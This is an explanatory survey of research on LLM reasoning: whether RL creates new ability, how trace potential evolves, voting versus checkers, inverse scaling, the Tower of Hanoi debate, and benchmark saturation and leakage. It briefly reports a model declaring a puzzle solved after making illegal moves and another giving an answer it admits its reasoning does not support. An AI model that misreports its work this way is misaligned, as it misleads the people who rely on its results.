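In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Neither model completed any problems from a newer benchmark. The researchers then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards improved the model steadily, and they took it past what the researchers treat as the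 base model's ceiling. The study thus weakens the case for random rewards and offers some support for the creation view.

Memorised problems can't explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards produced gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion further tokens of selected, task-focused text, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. In one run on the earlier version's responses, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run was the best of 16, and choosing it by test score uses the correct answers, which the random rewards did not, so the averages are a better guide.

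*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations based on the clip, memorised problems and model strength, and leaves the question open. Whichever explanation is right, a higher first-attempt score is weak evidence of new ability, particularly for a Qwen model on an old benchmark. But the coin-flip experiments don't show that correct rewards only bring out old habits. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words.

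### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 base model already wrote phrases similar to R1-Zero's "aha moment", which DeepSeek had presented as a sign of what reinforcement learning can produce. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace such behaviour to base models.

Yue and colleagues also print an example from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. An AIME problem gives the numbers of residents who own a ring, golf clubs, a spade and candy hearts, and asks how many own all four. The model first gets a negative number, notes that this is impossible, and starts again. Its second attempt leads to 900 = 1924, which it also rejects. Its third attempt gives the right answer, 73.

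Yue and colleagues selected this example by hand from 2,048 samples as a correct chain of thought, but its last attempt contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The four totals add up to 2,024, not 1,924, and the amount to subtract is 905, not 805. The method is right, and self-checking helped the model abandon two bad attempts. But a strict judge like the one Wen and colleagues used could reasonably fail the reasoning.

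So self-checking was present before reinforcement learning, but the training may have made it frequent and reliable enough to be useful. Words such as "wait" and "check" became much more common during R1-Zero's training, although counting words doesn't show how many of the checks worked. The habits a model starts with also affect how much it improves. Qu describes a study by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that started without habits such as verification and backtracking improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in those habits made reinforcement learning work much better.

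### Do the 2026 proofs settle it?

In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems. No finished proofs existed for them to memorise, so they can produce new mathematics, but this doesn't show which stage of training made that possible. The developers have not published how they trained the models, and outsiders can't test the base models on the same problems. A system that makes many attempts and keeps one that passes a proof checker is also working at a large $k$, where base models do best.

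The proofs suggest that the two views may be compatible on long problems. A base model that gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in $10^{46}$ attempts, if the steps are independent and it can't correct mistakes. Training that raises its reliability to 99.9% per step raises its chance of completing the proof to 37%. The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now solve a problem it would never have solved in practice. The published comparisons mostly use problems short enough for a base model to solve within 1,000 attempts, so they would miss this effect.

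### What a decisive experiment would need

Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with all of its training data known. Several other conditions follow from the weaknesses of the existing studies:

- **New problems that are hard to guess.** They should date from after pretraining, and software should check the whole solution, as it can for code and formal proofs. Thirty problems are too few.
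- **Enough attempts.** If a base model fails 1,024 times, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but not necessarily zero. A trained model that then solves the problem 30% of the time has improved at least a hundredfold.
- **A fair chance for the base model.** Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples in the prompt, while Bansal and colleagues gave them eight. Each model should get the prompt and sampling settings that suit it best, and the comparison should count tokens as well as attempts.
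- **Skills measured in advance.** Qu proposes testing the individual skills and the complete task before training, and predicting from these which problems the model will learn.
- **Other kinds of training for comparison.** Random rewards would show how much improvement needs no information about the answers. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions would show how much comes from repeating what it can already do.
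- **Long and varied training.** A few hundred steps on mathematics can't test the claim in *ProRL*.

Experiments on small models can meet most of these conditions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, for example, generates its pretraining data from a known set of rules, so software can check every step the model writes. The test is harder to repeat at the scale of the leading models because only their developers have the base models and training records.

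## What the reasoning text contains and when more of it helps

Most passages in a reasoning trace do one of five things: restate the problem, plan, calculate, check earlier work, or go back and try something else. Here is an invented trace, much shorter than a real one, for the earlier problem of adding up the primes below 20:

| Text of the trace | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I need the sum of all the primes below 20." | Restates the problem |
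| "I'll list them first, then add them up." | Plans |
| "1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 78." | Calculates |
| "Is the list right? 9 and 15 are multiples of 3, so they stay out." | Checks |
| "Wait, 1 isn't a prime. Without it the sum is 77." | Goes back and corrects |

Real traces are less orderly. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) prints part of one from a Qwen model distilled from R1. The problem is a variant of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This version has 18 disks, and the number of moves each disk makes must follow the Fibonacci sequence. The trace restates the task and describes the ordinary puzzle. Later, a sentence that begins "Alternatively" gives a new reading of the rules, and the next one begins "Wait" and repeats it almost word for word. The trace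 never mentions that the puzzle is impossible. The Fibonacci sequence starts 1, 1, so two disks would each have to get across in a single move, which the rules don't allow.

### How the chance of a right answer changes along a trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured which parts of a trace help. They cut a trace at some point, had the model finish it from there 128 times, and counted the right answers. The share of right answers estimates what they call the potential. For a problem $x$ with correct answer $y^*$ and a trace that begins with the tokens $c_1,\dots,c_t$, this is

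$$P(y=y^*\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_t)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. By the midpoint, half of its reasoning traces have a 60% chance of success, and the other half have a 20% chance. The average across all traces is still 40%, because the starting figure already accounts for everything the model might write. But three out of four successful traces come from the better half, so the average among successful traces has risen to 50%. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average among successful traces never falls from one token to the next.

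Individual traces are much more erratic. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and kept the correct ones, leaving out problems that a model always solved. The table gives the share of these traces with each pattern:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Jump from near zero at the end | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
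| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Sharp rises in the chance of success often come from a step a person would also find hard. On a geometry problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B made steady progress at first, then tried a standard inequality that didn't help, and its chance of success dropped sharply. The chance rose when the model found that two sides could be equal, and rose again when the model solved a cubic equation.

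Other rises in the chance of success are harder to explain. In one AIME problem, Aya walks 9 km and stops for coffee. The walk and the stop together take 4 hours at one walking speed and 2 hours 24 minutes at a speed 2 km/h faster. The task is to find the total time when she walks 0.5 km/h faster than the first speed. The hardest part for a person would be setting up the equations and solving them for the first speed, 2.5 km/h, but a small Qwen2.5 model's chance of success barely rose after it had done this. It rose much more during the remaining arithmetic, which gives 24 minutes for the coffee stop and 204 minutes in total.

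When the chance of a correct answer jumps at the very end of a trace, the model usually guessed. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote nearly a whole trace without improving its chances, then gave the right answer, 80, while stating that its reasoning did not support it. Such guesses inflate pass@k at large $k$, which supports Wen and colleagues' objection about base models that seem to catch up with trained ones.

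The useful steps also help other models. When Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of a trace from a stronger model, its accuracy improved significantly, even when the trace came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which writes quite differently.

### Longer traces, votes and checkers

Test-time compute can go into one longer trace or into several separate attempts at the same problem. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so they add less delay, but the system then has to choose among their answers. It can pick the most common answer, known as a majority vote, or the one rated best by a checker, such as a set of software tests or a model trained to score solutions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also describes methods in which a model revises an earlier attempt, but calls separate attempts the most common approach.

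OpenAI's announcement of o1 reported that the model scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scorer chose among 1,000.

Whether a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Take a model that is right 40% of the time. In the first case, its errors are scattered over six wrong answers that each come up 10% of the time. In the second, the other 60% of its responses all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the final choice is right, with ties broken at random:

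| Samples | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, one shared error | Perfect checker, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% | 92% |
| 15 | 86% | 21% | Over 99.9% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

With five samples and one shared error, the right answer wins only if at least three samples are right. The probability is

$$10\times0.4^3\times0.6^2+5\times0.4^4\times0.6+0.4^5\approx0.32$$

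With more samples, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore corrects occasional slips but makes a consistent misunderstanding more likely to win. A perfect checker can find a right answer even if only one sample contains it, so its column is the same as pass@k. Checking is nearly perfect for code with thorough tests and for formal proofs. Learned scorers are not close to perfect, and the better one in Lightman and colleagues' experiment beat a majority vote by only eight percentage points.

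Extra attempts can make up for a smaller model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes outperform much larger ones when both use the same test-time compute. But there is no general rule for how much a method will gain. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) explains that the gain depends on problem difficulty, feedback accuracy and sampling settings, among other things.

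### How accuracy grows with length

In the same announcement, OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against test-time compute. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, for example, going from 50% to 70% takes 16 times as much compute. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* describes roughly the same pattern for the number of separate samples. OpenAI did not number the compute axis, so outsiders could not work out how much compute a given score required.

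Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 examples and used software to control the length of its reasoning. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the marker that would end it and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues, and sometimes finds and corrects a mistake. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end marker early. With this method, s1 reached 57% on AIME 2024 using about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem. The gains levelled off after about six forced continuations, and forcing too many could cause repetitive loops.

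They also proposed a measure of how well a method uses extra tokens, which *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the average slope of the gains. If a model has accuracies $f_1,\dots,f_n$ at the token counts $a_1<\dots<a_n$, the measure averages the slope over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{f_j-f_i}{a_j-a_i}$$

Suppose a model scores 40% with 2,000 tokens, 50% with 4,000 and 54% with 8,000. The slopes between the three pairs of results are 5, 1 and 2.3 percentage points per thousand tokens, which average 2.8. The full curve is more informative than this average because it shows the gains levelling off, to only 1 point per thousand over the last 4,000 tokens.

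Longer traces help most when a task consists of many small steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many common words, then a sequence of words whose numbers they had to add up. Nothing needs planning, so the test measures only how long a model can carry out a simple procedure. Answering directly, even the 670-billion-weight DeepSeek V3 could not handle more than six words. For reasoning models, the researchers searched for the longest sequence that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

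| Model | Longest sequence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Majority voting improved results only marginally on this task. Voting can't help much when the sequence is so long that almost every attempt contains a mistake.

### Overlong and abandoned reasoning

On easy questions, a reasoning model often finds the answer early and then keeps reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its traces for four kinds of puzzle and checked each one with a simulator. On small puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then wrote wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it reached the right solution only after several wrong ones, so the extra length was useful. On large puzzles, it never found a right solution and often stuck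 to an early wrong one.

A model can also leave a good approach too soon. The sharp falls that Bachmann and colleagues measured show this, since the model would have done better to continue from the point before the fall. They found more sharp falls in reasoning models, and connect this with earlier reports that such models discard a right answer they have already found and explore flawed alternatives. Their figures support the comparison only within the Qwen family, because Llama-3.1-70B had about as many sharp falls as Qwen3-0.6B and more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B. The figures also come only from traces that ended in a right answer, so they leave out the cases where leaving a good approach led to a wrong one.

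### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. The simplest task begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but one to five irrelevant passages, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, separate the opening from the question. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with mathematical distractions and 2,500 with code.

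The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled condition, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget or, for OpenAI's models, the effort setting. In the natural condition, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long traces. With code distractions, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled condition. In the traces, the model focuses on the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the details. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions, and more reasoning improved its accuracy on the questions with code. But it did badly when the distractions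 resembled famous paradoxes, apparently because it treated a trivial question as the well-known hard one.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped the most. With five mathematical distractions, it was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. This drop is weak evidence that length does harm because it appeared only in the natural condition, where the researchers did not set the length. Confusion may have made the model write more, in which case cutting the trace short would not fix the answer. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence because its accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when the researchers set the length.

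Gema and colleagues found similar problems on two other kinds of task:

- **Predicting students' grades from facts about their lives.** With more reasoning, several models shifted from sensible predictors to plausible but misleading ones. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.
- **Logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.** Models had trouble keeping track of the clues in long traces, particularly when they chose the length themselves.

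The researchers designed these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the best-known argument that longer reasoning has a hard limit. They used puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules and check every move by computer.

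| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
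| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, which happened at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

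As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer traces until about the point where they started to fail, and then wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. This pattern was clearest in o3-mini. When the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included a complete method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

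### The objections

Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across, but the original tests used more pairs and counted every response to those puzzles as a failure. This objection is correct, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves out these cases. According to the revision, most models already failed with three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle.

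**The answers were too long.** At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. Lawsen also quotes a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, but length can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they stopped early to save space. But according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, and stopping early wouldn't explain a wrong move.

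**Listing moves is not a test of reasoning.** Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result shows that the models knew the method or could at least reproduce it. The program is short and appears in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory.

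Sinha and colleagues draw a distinction that fits most of these facts: the models had the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. This would explain why including the method in the prompt did not help. It also makes the collapse less mysterious. As with the 1,000-step proof described earlier, even a small, constant error rate makes a long solution unlikely if the model never corrects a mistake, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

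| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% |

A constant error rate doesn't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although the early moves are no harder. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs after about four moves, too few for small errors to add up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer in training data. If so, the model may have failed because it didn't know the method.

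### Repeating the tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position already reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable cases of River Crossing, Gemini took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty because the large puzzle repeats a simple pattern, while the small ones allow very few safe moves.

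Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that kept track of the disks, reported their position after every move and blocked illegal moves. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, usually because they got stuck in loops. But these tests ran each model only once per puzzle size and used the versions without reasoning, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models.

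A model can keep going after it makes an error. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows an attempt by Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off, to solve a seven-disk puzzle. The model made its first illegal move at move 23, continued for another 40 moves, and then declared the puzzle solved, although the solution takes 127 moves. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning make more errors when their earlier output contains errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning on did not have this problem.

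### Later models on the same kinds of puzzle

Newer models solve larger puzzles but still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in Apple's study, failed at much easier levels. Accuracy fell most between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro was the best at logic formulas, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of the Tower of Hanoi. Longer reasoning traces did not reliably improve accuracy on the harder levels.

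Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, and none solved a harder one. The required format may explain some of these failures, since the models had to write the grid as a single string of 81 characters and any formatting error counted as a failure.

If the problem is carrying out a long plan, splitting up the work should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for each move in a separate request and repeated the request until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time and its wrong answers for a given move are all the same. With a required lead of eight votes, the system would accept a wrong move about once in 300 million moves, so it would very probably complete the puzzle without a mistake.

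*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this method fails on Checker Jumping for the same reason voting failed in the earlier example with one shared error. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any single move. On Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Its errors on those few moves mostly agreed, so extra votes only confirmed them. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each colour.

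Their solution was to have the model work out the next eight moves, instead of one, when separate answers for a move disagreed, so that a bad choice could lead to a visible contradiction. The system then held a vote using these longer attempts, including some that started from earlier positions. This change raised the number of checkers of each colour in the puzzles o4-mini could solve from 11 to 13, which requires 195 moves. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared errors.

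## The benchmarks and how long they last

A benchmark for reasoning models should contain questions that take many steps that build on one another, because written reasoning helps most on those. For example, o1's lead over GPT-4o was far larger on MATH than on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The answers should be easy to check and hard to guess. The questions should not be in the training data, or a model may reproduce memorized answers.

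*LongCoT* tests models on 2,500 problems that take many steps to solve, in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each question is short, and leading models can manage each step on its own, but the steps depend on one another and a full solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Small errors add up over a long solution, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi.

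These benchmarks mostly test the kind of task that reasoning models were trained on, because reinforcement learning also requires checkable answers. The scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well the models do work that no program can check.

### Sample questions

The questions for GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI in this table are invented in the style of those tests. The others are real questions, shortened.

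| Type of test | Sample question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| School word problem (GSM8K) | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? | The final number must be 18 |
| Competition problem (AIME) | How many minutes does Aya's walk take, including the coffee stop? | The answer must be 204 |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA Diamond) | An excited atomic state lasts 2 nanoseconds on average before decaying to the ground state. How wide is the line it emits: 40, 80, 500 or 3,100 MHz? | The model must choose 80 |
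| Expert question (Humanity's Last Exam) | How many paired tendons does a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail support? | A language model compares the answer with the reference answer |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | Find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions, and calculate its value at 19 | Software compares the result with the stored answer, a 25-digit number |
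| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | Read up to 200,000 numbers and print the length of the longest stretch without a repeat | The program must pass hidden tests within a time limit |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Django, a web framework, accepts usernames that end in a line break. Fix it | Tests for the bug must now pass, and older tests must still pass |
| Grid puzzle (ARC-AGI) | Three pairs of grids show coloured squares falling to the bottom row. Do the same to a new grid | Every square must be right |

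The wrong options in the GPQA-style question come from plausible mistakes, such as leaving out a factor of 2π. A random guess is still right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 1,000 on AIME and almost never on the FrontierMath question.

Other tests need more elaborate scoring. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, accepts answers as numbers, formulas or Python functions, and an official server checks them. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a model can write a change to a real open-source project that a maintainer would accept. According to Artificial Analysis, the scoring combines hidden tests with a list of criteria that a language model judges. The score is zero if the model fails any "blocking" criterion or looks up the solution.

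### The main tests in December 2026

Most of the recent scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The announcement gives each model's best result across effort levels.

| Test | Content | Size | Scoring | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 test problems | Final number | Saturated; mid-sized chat models pass 90% |
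| MATH-500 | Competition problems | 500 | Final answer, in any equivalent form | Saturated; small distilled models passed 90% in 2025 |
| AIME | American mathematics exam | 30 new problems a year | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Leading models have largely mastered it |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | Choice of four | Saturated; GPT-6 Astra 96.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 2,500; 1,000 in the HLE-Diamond version | Match with a reference answer | In use; Claude Fable 5.1 65.0% with tools |
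| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 43 | Exact match | Saturated; GPT-6 Astra 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Grid puzzles | 100 and 120 in the official test sets | Exact grid | Nearly saturated; GPT-6 Astra 98.5% and 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games whose rules the player must discover | Games of several levels | Progress and number of actions, compared with people | GPT-6 Astra 99.9% with OpenAI's settings |
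| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, sorted by date | Over 1,000 | Hidden tests | Leading models have largely mastered it |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in open-source Python projects | 500 | Tests | OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 132 | Tests and judged criteria | In use; Claude Fable 5.2 49.1% |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 70; 40 in the hard subset | Official grading server | In use; Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the hard subset |
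| LongCoT | Long chains of dependent steps | 2,500 | Checkable final answer | 9.8% at release (GPT-5.2) |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on the test conditions. The organisation that runs the test reported a result of 63%, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCode figure is from Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6% in 2024. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%. That spread is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.

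FrontierMath's Tier 4 became too easy much faster, although it was designed to last. Its problems are original and vetted by mathematicians, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. A model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. In late 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in one run, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which matches 40 correct answers on its 41 private problems.

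OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but not the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, and five of them were among those 20, so it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI's access can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score either, because the model missed only one problem in total and so must have solved nearly all the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

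Developers stop reporting scores on saturated tests. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra leaves out GSM8K, MATH and AIME, which often appeared in announcements two years earlier. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its combined index, replacing three tests that leading models had largely mastered, including AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Another response is to remove the questions that leading models reliably solve. Artificial Analysis made the hard subset of CritPt v2 by removing the 30 of its 70 problems that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. The subset is more useful for comparing strong models, but the same model scores lower on it. A model that solves all 30 removed problems and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset.

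### Leaked questions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark that stopped being useful before models reached 100%. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500 for the Verified set. Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of these still contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

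By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the fault lay with the models or the tests. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

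- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** These reject correct solutions that differ from the original in some detail. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions. A working fix that uses another name fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** These check for things the task did not ask for. One original fix dealt with three bugs in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one of them and the tests cover all three.
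- **Other faults (5.1%).**

These percentages amount to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, three points above the record at the time. This is a rough ceiling, because the audit covered only the tasks that were difficult for o3, and a model can still pass some faulty tests.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning trace that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

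OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three had memorised at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one bug from a fragment of the bug's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identification number, reproduced the fix for the username bug shown in the table of sample questions, including the new pattern for valid names and the line numbers of the change.

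The study doesn't show how much of each model's score came from memorisation. But OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, so a gain on this benchmark may come from more exposure to its solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

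New questions test more directly for memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may explain part of the drop, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Either way, the 100% greatly overstates how well GPT-6 Astra would do on newly discovered vulnerabilities.

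LiveCodeBench records the date of every contest question, so testers can limit a test to questions published after a model's training data ends. AIME gets a new set of problems every year. FrontierMath keeps all but 12 of its problems private. Keeping problems private protects a test against leaks, but it means fewer people can spot its mistakes.

### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath had many mistakes. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. In one case, the grading software had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, and in the other, the problem was faulty. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

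The final count of errors was higher, at 42% of the problems. Epoch AI released the second version in June 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, more than a third in total. Faulty problems therefore explain part of the low scores on the first version, and the rise from 13% to 97.6% reflects both better models and corrected problems.

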